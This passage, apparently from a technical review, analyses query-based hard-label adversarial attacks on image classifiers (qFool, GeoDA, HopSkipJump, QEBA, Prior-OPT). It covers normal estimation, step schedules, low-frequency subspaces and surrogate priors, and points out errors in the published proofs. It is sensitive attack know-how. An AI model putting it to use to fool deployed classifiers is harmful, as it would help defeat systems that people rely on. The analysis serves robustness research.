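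| Radius relative to the appendix's proposal | Radius in units of D/d | h | Images with the correct label | Relative accuracy, no baseline | Relative accuracy, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 | no estimate |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.19 | 42% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.91 | 18% | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | no estimate |

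The peak falls where the experiment found it, but the choice R = D is arbitrary, and a flatter boundary would favour a longer radius. On a perfectly flat boundary, a longer radius can't make the estimate worse. The poorer estimates at 10 and 100 times the proposed radius therefore suggest that curvature or some other departure from flatness matters on a real network at those distances.

The public programs from Huawei and Holistic AI both start with a fixed radius of 0.1 times the pixel range, whatever the distance. After that, Huawei's program uses the main text's θ and δ. Holistic AI's sets θ to 0.01/√d and again multiplies it by √d × D, which gives a radius of 1% of D. The gap contributes at most 1 to h in either program, since θ cancels out. For a 224 by 224 colour image, however, Holistic AI's search takes 16 queries, compared with 26 for Huawei's, and its radius is about 1,500 times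 as long. On a ball with R = D, curvature alone would then add 1.9 to h, enough to make the labels very uneven. With R = 10D it would add only 0.19. Holistic AI's setting therefore relies on the boundary being fairly flat, while Huawei's relies on very precise arithmetic.

### qFool's feedback rule

qFool adjusts the length of its noise vectors using the labels it has already received. Liu and colleagues argue that where the boundary is nearly linear on the scale of the noise, about half of the labels should be adversarial. They compute ρ, which is 0.5 minus the adversarial share, and multiply the length ω by 1 + φρ, where φ is +1 or −1 and starts at −1. In each later iteration, φ becomes −sign(ρ) times its previous value.

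ρ is negative when too many images are adversarial, as happens when binary search leaves a gap. While this lasts, φ stays at −1 and the noise gets longer. For example, an adversarial share of 84% gives ρ = −0.34 and makes the noise 34% longer. An even split is a sensible target because, on a flat boundary or a ball, h alone determines both the loss of accuracy and the split.

The rule is slow, however, because one update lengthens the noise by at most half, even if every label is adversarial (ρ = −0.5). Liu and colleagues report that none of their 250 test images needed more than four iterations for a budget of 10,000 queries. If the rule makes one update between iterations, as their notation suggests, four iterations allow three updates, which can lengthen the noise by a factor of at most 3.4. Correcting noise that is ten times too short would take six updates. As printed, the rule is also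 erratic when too few images are adversarial, because φ then changes sign at every update and the noise alternately lengthens and shortens. The paper's claim that the rule can "always ensure" an even split is therefore too strong, and qFool still depends on a reasonable initial noise length.

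## What does each attack do with the estimated normal, and when does that shrink the perturbation?

After estimating the normal, the attacker uses it to find a new boundary point. Untargeted qFool and GeoDA return to the source image and search along the estimated normal from there. HopSkipJump and targeted qFool step off the current boundary point along the estimated normal and then search back towards the source image. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with a flat boundary and an exact normal, searching from the source image found the smallest perturbation at once. With the rough estimates that a practical number of queries gives on a photograph, the same search can make the perturbation several times longer.

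### Searching along the normal

Each iteration of GeoDA has three steps:

1. Estimate the normal at the current boundary point.
2. Start at the source image and move in the estimated direction until the label changes, using a binary search to locate the change.
3. Take the image found there as the next boundary point.

The attacker uses the old boundary point only as the place to estimate the normal. The second step does not use that point's distance from the source image.

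Untargeted qFool does the same but adjusts the number of queries at each boundary point as it runs. It starts with a small batch, estimates the normal and searches from the source image. It then adds another batch at the same point, re-estimates the normal from all the labels collected there, and searches again. When the improvement no longer justifies another batch, it moves to the new boundary point. Liu and colleagues found that with 10,000 queries, more than 30% of their images needed only two iterations, and that the last iteration used most of the queries.

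GeoDA also has a version that changes as few pixel values as possible. It takes a boundary point and a normal from the Euclidean attack, picks the k pixel values where the normal has its largest components, and moves each to the end of its range. A binary search finds the smallest k that crosses the estimated flat boundary. The search uses no queries because it doesn't test candidates on the classifier, so the final image may still get the correct label. With 10,000 queries, Rahmati and colleagues fooled an ImageNet network on 91% of images by changing a median of 2.4% of the pixel values. SparseFool, a white-box attack, succeeded on every image and changed only 0.23%.

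### Stepping off the boundary and returning

HopSkipJump starts iteration t with a binary search for a boundary point and estimates the normal there. It then moves from that point along the estimated normal by D/√t, halving the step if necessary until the resulting image is adversarial. The next iteration's binary search runs from this image back to the source image.

Under the maximum norm, the step changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate. To return toward the original image, the attack then clips each pixel value to a range around its original value and uses binary search to find how narrow that range can be.

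The halving rule checks only the label, not the distance. On a flat boundary, a step along any estimate with a positive cosine accuracy c leads further into the adversarial region, so the first step always passes. The rule matters when the adversarial region is narrow or the estimate points the wrong way. If the estimate points the wrong way, the step is halved until it is too short to cross the small gap left by the binary search, and the iteration makes almost no progress.

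Targeted qFool also steps off the boundary and returns, but its step is a small distance s. Liu and colleagues give neither a value nor a schedule for s. They chose small steps because the source image and the starting image of the target class can be far apart, so they did not expect the boundary between them to be flat. With these steps, the boundary point moves along the boundary towards a stationary point.

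### What an inaccurate normal does on a flat boundary

The effect of an inaccurate normal is easiest to calculate on a flat boundary. With the source image at the origin, the height of an image or vector is its component along the true normal. An image is adversarial if its height is greater than r. The current boundary point has height r and is at distance D from the source. The estimated normal is a unit vector with height c.

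Moving a distance x from the source image along the estimated normal gives a height of xc. The search therefore reaches the boundary at a distance of

r/c.

This result doesn't depend on the previous D. The search makes the perturbation longer whenever c is less than r/D, the cosine between the true normal and the direction from the source image to the current boundary point. The search replaces that direction with the estimated normal even when the estimate is less accurate.

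For step and return, let η be the length of the step divided by D, and let a = cD/r, the accuracy of the estimate relative to that of the direction already held. The step raises the height from r to r(1 + ηa). If D is well above r, the step is nearly perpendicular to the direction from the source image, so by Pythagoras the length grows from D to D√(1 + η²). Returning to the boundary shrinks the whole vector until its height is r again, which divides its length by 1 + ηa. One iteration therefore multiplies D by

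√(1 + η²) / (1 + ηa).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best step is η = a, which multiplies D by 1/√(1 + a²). This factor is below 1 whenever c is positive, so even a very poor estimate can shrink the perturbation if the step is short enough. Steps above η = 2a/(1 − a²) make the perturbation longer if a is less than 1, but no step does if a is 1 or more.

For example, let r = 1, D = 10 and c = 0.02, which is roughly the accuracy that 100 queries give on an ImageNet picture. Then a = 0.2.

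| Method | New perturbation size |
|---|---|
| Step and return, η = 0.1 | 9.85 |
| Step and return, η = 0.2 | 9.81 |
| Step and return, η = 0.42 | 10.0 |
| Step and return, η = 1 | 11.8 |
| Step and return, η = 10 | 33.5 |
| Search along the normal | 50 |

As the step gets longer, the original boundary point contributes less to the final direction, which approaches r/c. A search along the normal is therefore the limiting case of an infinitely long step. This is ideal when the normal is exact, but Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) warn in *CGBA* that an inaccurate estimate may not reduce the perturbation as expected.

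### When a noisy normal stalls the search

Suppose an attacker searches along the estimated normal and spends 100 queries on each estimate. On a flat boundary and a 224 by 224 colour image, each search ends with a perturbation of about 49r. More iterations don't help, because each one makes a new estimate of the same accuracy without using the previous ones. Only a more accurate estimate can shrink the perturbation further, and reaching 2r requires c = 0.5, which takes about 79,000 queries.

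A step of fixed relative length also stalls, but later. With η = 1 and 100 queries per estimate, the perturbation stops shrinking at about 20r. HopSkipJump lowers this limit as it runs by shortening the relative step to 1/√t and using more queries for each estimate. The table shows the perturbation sizes below which another iteration is expected to enlarge it on a flat boundary. The last column gives the corresponding limit for a search along the normal with the same estimate.

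| Iteration | Queries for the estimate | c | η | Limit for step and return | Limit for a search along the normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.021 | 1.00 | 20r | 49r |
| 10 | 316 | 0.037 | 0.32 | 4.4r | 27r |
| 42 | 648 | 0.052 | 0.15 | 2.0r | 19r |

The table accounts for the step not being exactly perpendicular to the direction from the source image. This matters near the minimum, where the simple formula would give a limit of 1.5r instead of 2.0r in iteration 42.

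HopSkipJump's schedule works well on a flat boundary if the attack starts far away. From D = 40r, it reaches 31r after one iteration, 10r after ten and 3.8r after 42, which is about as many iterations as 20,000 queries allow. With the best possible step each time, it would reach 3.7r. But the schedule loses part of the benefit of a closer start. From D = 10r, the first two iterations increase the perturbation to 12r, and it takes six iterations and about 1,080 queries to get back to roughly 10r. An attacker who starts with a small perturbation should therefore begin with a shorter step.

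A step of fixed absolute length s, which the targeted qFool algorithm appears to use, has the opposite problem, because the relative step s/D grows as D shrinks while the useful relative step, a = cD/r, gets smaller. For small a, progress stops at about D = √(sr/(2c)), which is 5 when r = 1, c = 0.02 and s = 1. A smaller s lowers this limit but slows the approach to it.

In these stalls, the perturbation doesn't shrink even when the attacker uses the estimated normal. It also stops shrinking while an attack is estimating a normal, but that pause ends when the attacker uses the estimate. Maho and colleagues show such pauses as flat stretches in the curves for HopSkipJump and GeoDA on one picture of a lizard.

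### Keeping or discarding earlier progress

With the best step, the result of one iteration of step and return can also be written as

(r/D_new)² = (r/D_old)² + c².

The new estimate adds its squared accuracy, c², to that of the current direction. When the number of queries is far below the dimension, c² is proportional to the number of queries, so several small estimates together are as useful as one estimate that uses all their queries. HopSkipJump gets this benefit without storing old estimates, because the direction to each new boundary point is a weighted sum of the starting direction and every estimate so far.

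On a flat boundary, GeoDA's final perturbation depends only on its last estimate of the normal, so the earlier iterations don't help. With its settings for a budget of 20,000 queries, GeoDA runs 14 iterations and uses about 5,900 queries for the last estimate. This gives c = 0.155 and a final perturbation of 6.4r, compared with 3.8r for HopSkipJump with the same budget. GeoDA would reach 3.6r if it averaged the labelled perturbations from all its iterations.

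Rahmati and colleagues similarly suggest taking a weighted average of the new and previous estimates, or drawing more of the random noise from the direction of the previous estimate. They recommend giving recent estimates more weight, which makes sense on a curved boundary, where older estimates describe the normal at a different point. But the published GeoDA algorithm uses neither method.

Rahmati and colleagues found that using the whole budget on one estimate of the normal gave a worse result than either splitting it evenly over several iterations or following their own growing schedule. If the boundary were flat, a single estimate would be the best choice for an attacker who searches along the normal. Repeating the search must therefore have a benefit that the flat-boundary calculation leaves out, which they attribute to curvature.

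Comparisons between GeoDA and HopSkipJump don't settle which search is better in practice. The table gives median Euclidean perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks.

| Experiment | GeoDA, 1,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | GeoDA, 20,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and colleagues, ImageNet | 11.76 | 14.56 | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| Reza and colleagues, ImageNet | 8.41 | 13.42 | 2.20 | 1.79 |
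| Reza and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.41 | 0.53 | 1.12 | 0.14 |

In the first row, GeoDA does better at both budgets, contrary to the flat calculation. The query counts in that row are in some doubt, because an appendix to the GeoDA paper lists the same medians, 11.76 and 1.06, for 500 and 10,000 queries on the same type of network. In the second row, GeoDA does better early and worse later, even though it had the advantage of sampling from a smaller space than HopSkipJump. Rahmati is an author of both papers, so a careless rerun by a rival probably doesn't explain the difference.

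On CIFAR-10, where both attacks used the full space, GeoDA's final perturbation was eight times as large as HopSkipJump's. Noise in the estimated normal can't explain a gap that large. With 3,072 dimensions and 20,000 queries, the calculation for a flat boundary gives 1.35r for GeoDA and at best 1.12r for step and return, a difference of only a fifth. The rest must come from curvature, a poorly chosen noise strength or some other problem.

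### None of the published algorithms rejects a longer perturbation

An attacker can compute the distance between two images without queries, so it could easily detect when an iteration has moved the boundary point farther from the source image. The pseudocode for all three attacks lacks this check. Each algorithm continues from the latest boundary point and returns the last one, even if an earlier one was closer. HopSkipJump computes the distance in every iteration, but only to set the sampling radius and the step size.

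qFool's rule for adding more queries looks like such a check, but it measures how far the new image is from the old boundary point, not from the source image. A long move in a bad direction therefore counts as a large change. The printed inequality also runs the wrong way. According to the text, qFool should stop adding queries when the rate of improvement becomes too low, but in the pseudocode a low rate is the condition for continuing.

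Keeping the closest image found so far would protect the final result, but it wouldn't help a stalled search move forward. If GeoDA rejected a longer perturbation and estimated the normal again at the old boundary point with the same number of queries, it would probably fail again unless it combined the new labels with the old ones. HopSkipJump could instead keep the estimate and try a shorter step, since another return search takes far fewer queries than a new estimate.

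An attacker can check whether a new direction is better with one query, by moving the current distance D from the source image in that direction and querying the image there. If that image is adversarial, the boundary lies closer than D. Reza and colleagues use this test when choosing among several starting images for a targeted attack, and run a binary search only in directions that pass. Their main attack avoids longer perturbations by searching along a semicircle on which no point is further from the source image than the current point.

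### What HopSkipJump's convergence theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that HopSkipJump converges to a stationary point if it is given the exact normal, the classifier has two classes, and the attack returns exactly to the boundary. The function S, whose sign determines the label, must be twice differentiable, its gradient must not change too fast, and the gradient's length on the boundary must stay above some positive value. The step in iteration t is D/t^q, with q strictly between ½ and 1. The cosine between the normal and the direction from the source image then approaches 1, differing from it by at most a constant times t^(q−1).

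The proof compares the squared distance to the source image before and after each iteration. A step of relative length η = t^(−q) reduces this squared distance by an amount proportional to η as long as the two directions are not yet parallel, but curvature can increase it by an amount proportional to η². If q is below 1, the step lengths sum to infinity, so the shrinking steps can't stop the attack before it reaches a stationary point. The squared step lengths have a finite sum if q is above ½, which limits the total increase that curvature can cause.

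The actual algorithm uses q = ½, just outside the permitted range. The squared steps are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so the proof no longer applies. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say the theorem suggests this choice. The mismatch may not matter much in practice, since the squared steps add up to only 4.3 over 42 iterations.

The proof also has a gap at the end, where it shows that a certain sum over all iterations is finite and concludes that the terms must shrink faster than 1/t. A series whose terms are 1/t when t is a perfect square and zero otherwise has a finite sum, yet infinitely many of its terms equal 1/t. Convergence can still be proved, because the steps shrink and the cosine therefore changes less and less from one iteration to the next, but the proof doesn't establish the stated speed.

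The theorem's larger limitation is that it assumes the exact normal. HopSkipJump's first estimate on an ImageNet picture is almost 89 degrees off, so we can conclude little from the theorem about the attack in practice. The calculation above shows that, on a flat boundary, any estimate with positive accuracy is enough for the attack to approach r if the steps shrink slowly. But even with the best possible steps, getting within 10% of r on a 224 by 224 colour image takes about 1.1 million queries.

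### What GeoDA's theorems guarantee

Rahmati and colleagues make a stronger claim in their first theorem, that the attack converges to the smallest perturbation r. They assume unlimited queries, which make the estimated normal exact, and a boundary whose curvature κ satisfies κr < 1. Each iteration should then eventually multiply the excess distance, D − r, by a constant λ below 1.

The proof treats the boundary as part of a sphere of radius R = 1/κ. When the source image lies inside the sphere, the law of sines shows how the angle between the search direction and the best direction changes. Its sine is multiplied by D/R in each iteration. Near the minimum, D is close to r and the excess distance is proportional to the square of the angle, so the excess is multiplied by

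λ = (r/R)² = (κr)².

The paper arrives at a different rate, r²(R − r)/(R²(R + r)), because one line of the proof places the source image at a distance of R + r from the centre of the sphere instead of R − r. The attack still converges, but more slowly than the formula suggests. With r = R/2, the excess shrinks to a quarter in each iteration, not to a twelfth. The printed rate can't exceed about 0.09 for any r and R, although the experiments use λ = 0.6. (Rahmati and colleagues chose that value because it worked best on ten images, so it isn't a measurement of the curvature.)

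For a source image outside the sphere, the distance grows from one iteration to the next according to the appendix, which would contradict the theorem. With the sign corrected, the rate near the minimum is again (r/R)².

The proof also requires the squared tangent of the starting angle to be at most 0.2R/r, a condition that the theorem doesn't mention. The attack therefore has to begin in a fairly good direction unless the boundary is very flat. For example, at D = 10r on a nearly flat boundary, the squared tangent is 99, so R would have to be at least 495r. The guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation also depends on the spherical model, because a real boundary can have several stationary points.

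Theorem 2 adds the effect of a limited number of queries. After T iterations, it puts the excess distance within e of λᵀ(D₀ − r), where D₀ is the starting distance and

e = γ × the sum of λ^(T−i) r_i/√N_i over all iterations i.

Here N_i is the number of queries in iteration i, r_i is the distance an exact normal would have given, and γ is about 390 for a 224 by 224 colour image at 95% confidence. The first term approaches zero as the number of iterations grows, but the error term remains for any finite number of queries. The factor λ^(T−i) shrinks the errors from early iterations, so GeoDA gives later iterations more queries. To minimise e for a fixed query budget, the number of queries should grow by a factor of λ^(−2/3) per iteration, or 1.41 for λ = 0.6.

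With GeoDA's settings for 20,000 queries, e is at least 17r, so the theorem allows a final perturbation of more than 18r. The theorem's bound is also not quite correct. On a flat boundary, λ is zero and the theorem allows an excess of at most 39r for a single estimate from 100 queries, but the search ends at 49r, an excess of 48r. The bound fails for any single estimate from fewer than about 11,600 queries.

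The cause is that the proof of Theorem 2 takes the error limit in the paper's Lemma 2, which is for an average whose true length is 0.80, and applies it to a vector of length 1 without dividing by 0.80. The proof then multiplies r_i by the length of the estimated normal to get the new distance. That length is always 1, so this would mean no error, but the search distance depends on the estimate's direction, through r/c. Dividing by 0.80 raises the limit in the example to 49r, just enough to cover the actual excess. It doesn't change the best division of the queries, because it multiplies every term of e by the same amount.

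## How can a usable normal be had for fewer queries?

The accuracy of the estimated normal grows only with the square root of the number of queries, so adding queries is an inefficient way to improve it. An attacker with a fixed number of queries can instead divide them better between iterations, draw the random perturbations from a subspace with fewer dimensions, or use a direction from another network.

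### Dividing a budget between iterations

On a 224 by 224 colour image, HopSkipJump's binary search uses 26 queries per iteration. This is 21% of the queries in the first iteration but 4% in the fortieth, because HopSkipJump uses 100√t queries to estimate the normal in iteration t. A budget of 20,000 queries therefore covers 42 iterations, with about 1,100 queries used for searches. If every estimate used 100 queries, the same budget would cover 158 iterations, and searches would use about 4,100 queries.

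If the boundary is flat and the attacker always takes the best step, larger estimates give HopSkipJump no advantage over several small ones, which add up to the same accuracy. On a curved boundary, small estimates are better because each one describes the normal only near the point where the attacker made it. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* reports that in attacks on a Swin Transformer, an image classifier, using fewer random vectors per estimate worked better early on and worse later.

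qFool stops adding batches at a boundary point when the gain per query falls too low. On a flat boundary, raising the number of queries from 100 to 200 shortens the search along the normal from 49r to 34r. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 shortens it only from 15.4r to 14.7r, so the same hundred queries gain a twentieth as much. Liu and colleagues defend leaving most of the queries to the last iteration, because the cheap early ones bring the boundary point closer to the best one, where the flat approximation is more accurate. The rule is greedy, however, because it doesn't consider what the next batch would gain at a new boundary point.

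GeoDA fixes in advance how many queries N_i to spend in each iteration i. Its error term e, from the previous section, contains λ^(T−i) r_i/√N_i for each iteration, and one more query in iteration i lowers this by about λ^(T−i) r_i/(2N_i^(3/2)). At the optimum, this reduction is the same in every iteration, because otherwise moving a query to an iteration with a larger reduction would lower the total error. N_i is therefore proportional to (λ^(−i) r_i)^(2/3). Theorem 3 of the paper assumes that the distances r_i are constant, so N_i grows by a factor of λ^(−2/3) per iteration.

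With λ = 0.6 the factor is 1.406, and Rahmati and colleagues start with 70 queries. After T iterations the total is

70 × (1.406ᵀ − 1) / 0.406.

This reaches 20,000 at T = 13.98, in agreement with the 14 iterations they report.

| Iteration | GeoDA, queries for the estimate | HopSkipJump, queries for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 190 | 200 |
| 7 | 540 | 265 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 316 |
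| 14 | 5,900 | 374 |

The same sum gives 5.6 iterations for 1,000 queries and 10.0 for 5,000, and the paper reports 6 and 10. The conflicting budgets in the appendix (see the previous section), 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries, would need about 4, 8 and 12 iterations. The query counts in the main text are therefore more likely to be correct, unless Rahmati and colleagues calculated the iterations from the budgets instead of counting them.

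Early estimates can be rough because later iterations correct their errors. With λ = 0.6, an error from the first of 14 iterations shrinks to about 0.1% of its original size by the end. Rahmati and colleagues add that the noise is small at first compared with the possible improvement. But the geometric schedule treats r_i as constant, which gives the first estimates somewhat too few queries. If r_i were eight times as large at the start as at the end, the first iteration should get four times as many queries as the schedule gives it.

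### Sampling in fewer dimensions

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so much of the normal usually consists of smooth patterns. An attacker can therefore use only smooth perturbations. qFool and GeoDA build them with the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. The attacker keeps the m waves with the lowest frequencies, gives them random strengths and adds them up, then queries, weights and averages the resulting perturbations as before.

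Li and colleagues define ρ as the length of the part of the normal inside the chosen subspace, divided by its full length. The rest of the normal is perpendicular to every perturbation in the subspace, so on a flat boundary it has no effect on the labels. The attacker can therefore estimate only the direction of the part inside, and the cosine between that direction and the true normal is ρ. For B queries, with B far below m, the accuracy is

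c ≈ ρ √(2B/(πm)).

With unlimited queries it approaches ρ and can't go higher.

At small query budgets, estimating the normal in the subspace instead of the full space multiplies the accuracy by ρ√(d/m). For a random subspace, ρ ≈ √(m/d), so this factor is about 1 and the subspace only caps the accuracy. The benefit must therefore come from choosing a subspace that contains much of the normal. Liu and colleagues justify subspaces by arguing that a limited number of vectors covers fewer dimensions more evenly, but that would be equally true of a random subspace.

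In their ImageNet experiments, Li and colleagues reached ρ = 0.5 with a sixteenth of the dimensions. They say this raises the expected cosine for 100 queries from about 0.02 to "around 0.06", but their formula gives 0.04, and 0.06 would require ρ = 0.73. The table compares their subspace with the full space and with a random subspace of the same size, all on a flat boundary.

| Queries | Full space, 150,528 dimensions | 9,408 dimensions, ρ = 0.5 | 9,408 random dimensions, ρ = 0.25 |
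|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Sampling in the full space gives a better estimate than sampling in the subspace only above about 59,000 queries per estimate, far more than these attacks use on large images. If a CIFAR-10 image had the same ρ in a sixteenth of its dimensions, the full space would become better at only 1,200 queries.

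Sampling from a subspace also makes the labels less sensitive to the gap left by binary search. With ρ = 0.5 and a sixteenth of the dimensions, a perturbation typically has twice as large a component along the normal as a full-space perturbation of the same length. This halves the gap's contribution to h, which determines how uneven the labels are.

The cap also limits how small the perturbation can get. On a flat boundary, a search along a normal from the subspace can't end closer than r/ρ, which is 2r for ρ = 0.5. If a network's normals lay mostly in high-frequency waves and ρ were 0.1, the search would stall at 10r or more. The labels at an exact boundary point would still split evenly, so the attacker couldn't detect the problem from them.

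Rahmati and colleagues report that low-frequency sampling made GeoDA's perturbations about 27% smaller. Their medians show that the gain depends on the budget.

| Queries | Euclidean, full space | Euclidean, subspace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.76 | 8.16 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 3.35 | 2.51 | 25% |
| 20,000 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 5% |

The shrinking gain is consistent with a cap on c, although the experiment didn't measure ρ. Under the maximum norm, the gain grows with the number of queries. The subspace version's perturbation is 58% smaller at 1,000 queries and 67% smaller at 20,000. GeoDA uses only the signs of the estimated normal's components under this norm, so the cap doesn't apply directly.

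For qFool, Liu and colleagues tried subspaces of different sizes on 250 training images. Sizes between 70 by 70 and 90 by 90 waves worked best, and they chose 75 by 75. In a test on 50 images with up to 10,000 queries, this subspace reduced the perturbation by 27% on VGG-19, 37% on ResNet-50 and 15% on Inception-v3. These percentages compare distances, converted from the squared distances they reported.

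### Which subspace, and how large?

QEBA follows HopSkipJump except that it uses a subspace, and Li and colleagues tested three, each with 9,408 dimensions. One consists of 56 by 56 images enlarged to full size by interpolation, and another of sums of low-frequency cosine waves. For the third, they computed 280,000 gradients, each averaged over five other networks, and kept the directions in which these gradients varied most.

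The paper tested targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images. The table shows the share of attacks that came within each Euclidean distance of the source image, with the distances converted from the paper's thresholds for mean squared error.

| Queries and distance | HopSkipJump | Interpolation | Cosine waves | Other networks' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 queries, 12.3 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
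| 20,000 queries, 12.3 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 20,000 queries, 3.9 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

Each pair of images accounts for two percentage points, so we can't rank the three subspaces from these results. But they suggest that collecting gradients from other networks is unnecessary, since using smooth perturbations works about as well. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients were too few to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

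A smaller subspace needs fewer queries but usually contains less of the normal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, prove that this trade-off gives an optimal subspace size. They also show that, on a flat boundary with linear sampling, the expected estimate has a cosine of ρ with the normal, the best that any direction in the subspace can achieve. For the full space, they lower the constant in HopSkipJump's bias bound from 9/8 to 1/2. In the earlier example, where the gradient of S changes by at most 10% over the distance D, this raises the guaranteed cosine from 0.989 to 0.995.

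The best subspace size should depend on the number of queries. If ρ = (m/d)^(1/4), which gives 0.5 at a sixteenth of the dimensions and 1 for the full space, accuracy on a flat boundary is highest at m = 2B/π. That is 64 dimensions for 100 queries and 6,400 for 10,000. With 100 queries, 64 dimensions would give c = 0.10, compared with 0.041 for QEBA's 9,408. Real normals need not follow this formula, but whenever ρ grows steadily with m, the best subspace size increases with the number of queries.

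Zhang and colleagues' attack, PSBA, chooses the subspace size by trial. They train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, on gradients from any available model. They raise its resolution in steps, for example from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 and 28 by 28. After each step they run the attack on validation images, and they stop if the average distance after 1,000 queries gets worse. They report that the best size varies little between models and data sets. Because the test stops at 1,000 queries, it may choose too small a subspace for a longer attack.

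A generator, unlike a fixed set of waves, can bend the subspace and stretch some directions more than others. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that curved and flat versions each did better under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues show that the estimate improves if the generator stretches perturbations more along the normal than in other directions. An attacker with another network can try to do this directly by computing that network's normal and strengthening the noise in that direction.

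### Borrowing a direction from another network

Images that fool one network often fool another, which suggests that their decision boundaries have similar orientations. A direction computed on an available network, the surrogate, can therefore serve as a first guess at the target's normal. Researchers call this guess a transfer prior. To use it, the attacker needs a surrogate for a similar task as well as the target's labels.

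GeoDA can include the borrowed direction, a unit vector g, in the covariance of its noise:

Σ = βI + (1 − β)gg^T.

The noise then has variance 1 along g and variance β in every perpendicular direction. At β = 1 the attack ignores g, and smaller values rely on it more. If w is the true normal and α = g·w is the cosine between the two, the average of the weighted perturbations approaches a multiple of

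βw + (1 − β)αg.

It doesn't matter whether g points forwards or backwards, because the labels determine the sign. But a g almost perpendicular to the normal is a problem, because the average is still biased towards g, and more queries don't remove that bias. The table shows this for a 224 by 224 colour image and a flat boundary. The useful direction has α = 0.1, and the useless one has α = 0.0026, which is typical of a random direction.

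| β | Useful g, 100 queries | Useful g, unlimited | Useless g, 100 queries | Useless g, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 1 | 0.021 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.36 |
| 0.00001 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

β has to be very small to make a difference, because the noise in the other 150,527 directions adds up. Even β = 0.5 raises the accuracy for a useful g by less than 1%. At β = 0.00001, the attack in effect returns g whether or not g is any good. Since the attacker knows Σ, they could correct the lean by multiplying the average by the inverse of Σ, but this would also magnify the random error in all the other directions.

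Rahmati and colleagues recommend choosing β according to how much the attacker trusts g. They took g from a ResNet-34 to attack a ResNet-50 and reported a significantly better estimate. The two networks belong to the same family, so the result doesn't show what happens when the surrogate is a poor match.

### Measuring whether the borrowed direction is useful

*Boosting Ray Search* criticises earlier attacks for choosing the prior's weight by trial and error, and proposes two alternatives. Both build on Sign-OPT, which looks for the direction from the source image in which the boundary is nearest. The simpler one, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the prior as another random vector and uses a single label to give it a weight of +1 or −1. This makes poor use of even an excellent prior. With 200 vectors in 3,072 dimensions, the accuracy without a prior is 0.204. Adding one prior can raise it to 0.215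 at most, and a perfect prior lowers it to 0.07 because the other 199 vectors outweigh it.

Prior-OPT instead measures how useful the prior is:

1. Find the surrogate's boundary in the current search direction and compute its gradient there. This uses no queries to the target.
2. Combine random vectors perpendicular to the prior into a single vector, using one label for each.
3. Use binary searches on the target to measure how the distance to its boundary changes when the search direction moves slightly along the prior, and then along the combined vector. Weight each by the change.

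If the first search finds no change, the prior gets no weight. In theory, the squared accuracy is about α² + (1 − α²)c₀², where c₀ is the accuracy from random vectors alone. In the example above, a prior with α = 0.3 would raise the accuracy from 0.20 to 0.36. For a 224 by 224 colour image, a single prior should improve the estimate if α is above about 0.002, a threshold that even a random direction often exceeds.

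The experimental results are less favourable. The table gives mean Euclidean perturbations for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 queries, on the assumption that the surrogates were added in the order the paper lists them, starting with ResNet-50.

| Target | No prior | ResNet-50 as surrogate | Several surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.61 (five) |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 5.95 | 2.16 (five) |
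| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.63 | 2.58 (five) |
| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.61 (two) |

Using ResNet-50 as a surrogate more than halves the perturbation on ResNet-101, which has a similar architecture. On ViT, which has a very different one, it makes the perturbation 14% larger, but adding a second surrogate more similar to ViT makes the perturbation smaller than it is with no surrogate. In targeted attacks on ViT, surrogates give slightly smaller perturbations at 1,000 queries but larger ones at 20,000, when the mean is 8.27 with no surrogate, 11.07 with one and 12.65 with two.

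Measuring the prior's weight doesn't fully protect the attack from a bad surrogate. The theorem covers the accuracy of a single estimate, assumes exact measurements and leaves out the queries used by the extra binary searches. In a targeted attack, the line that reaches the target class on the attacked network may miss that class on the surrogate. The attack then has to choose a different class for the surrogate, which may make the borrowed gradient less relevant.

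The closest test for HopSkipJump's own estimator is SQBA (2024). *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes SQBA as combining that estimator with surrogate gradients. In the ViT experiment, SQBA with the surrogate ConViT reached 12.9 after 1,000 queries, against 37.8 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, SQBA reached 4.45 and HopSkipJump 5.64. A prior is most valuable while the attacker's own estimates are poor, so its advantage should shrink as labels accumulate. The benefit of a good starting image can shrink in the same way. When Prior-OPT began from an image that already fooled the surrogate, its perturbation on ViT was 32% smaller at 1,000 queries but only 4% smaller at 10,000.

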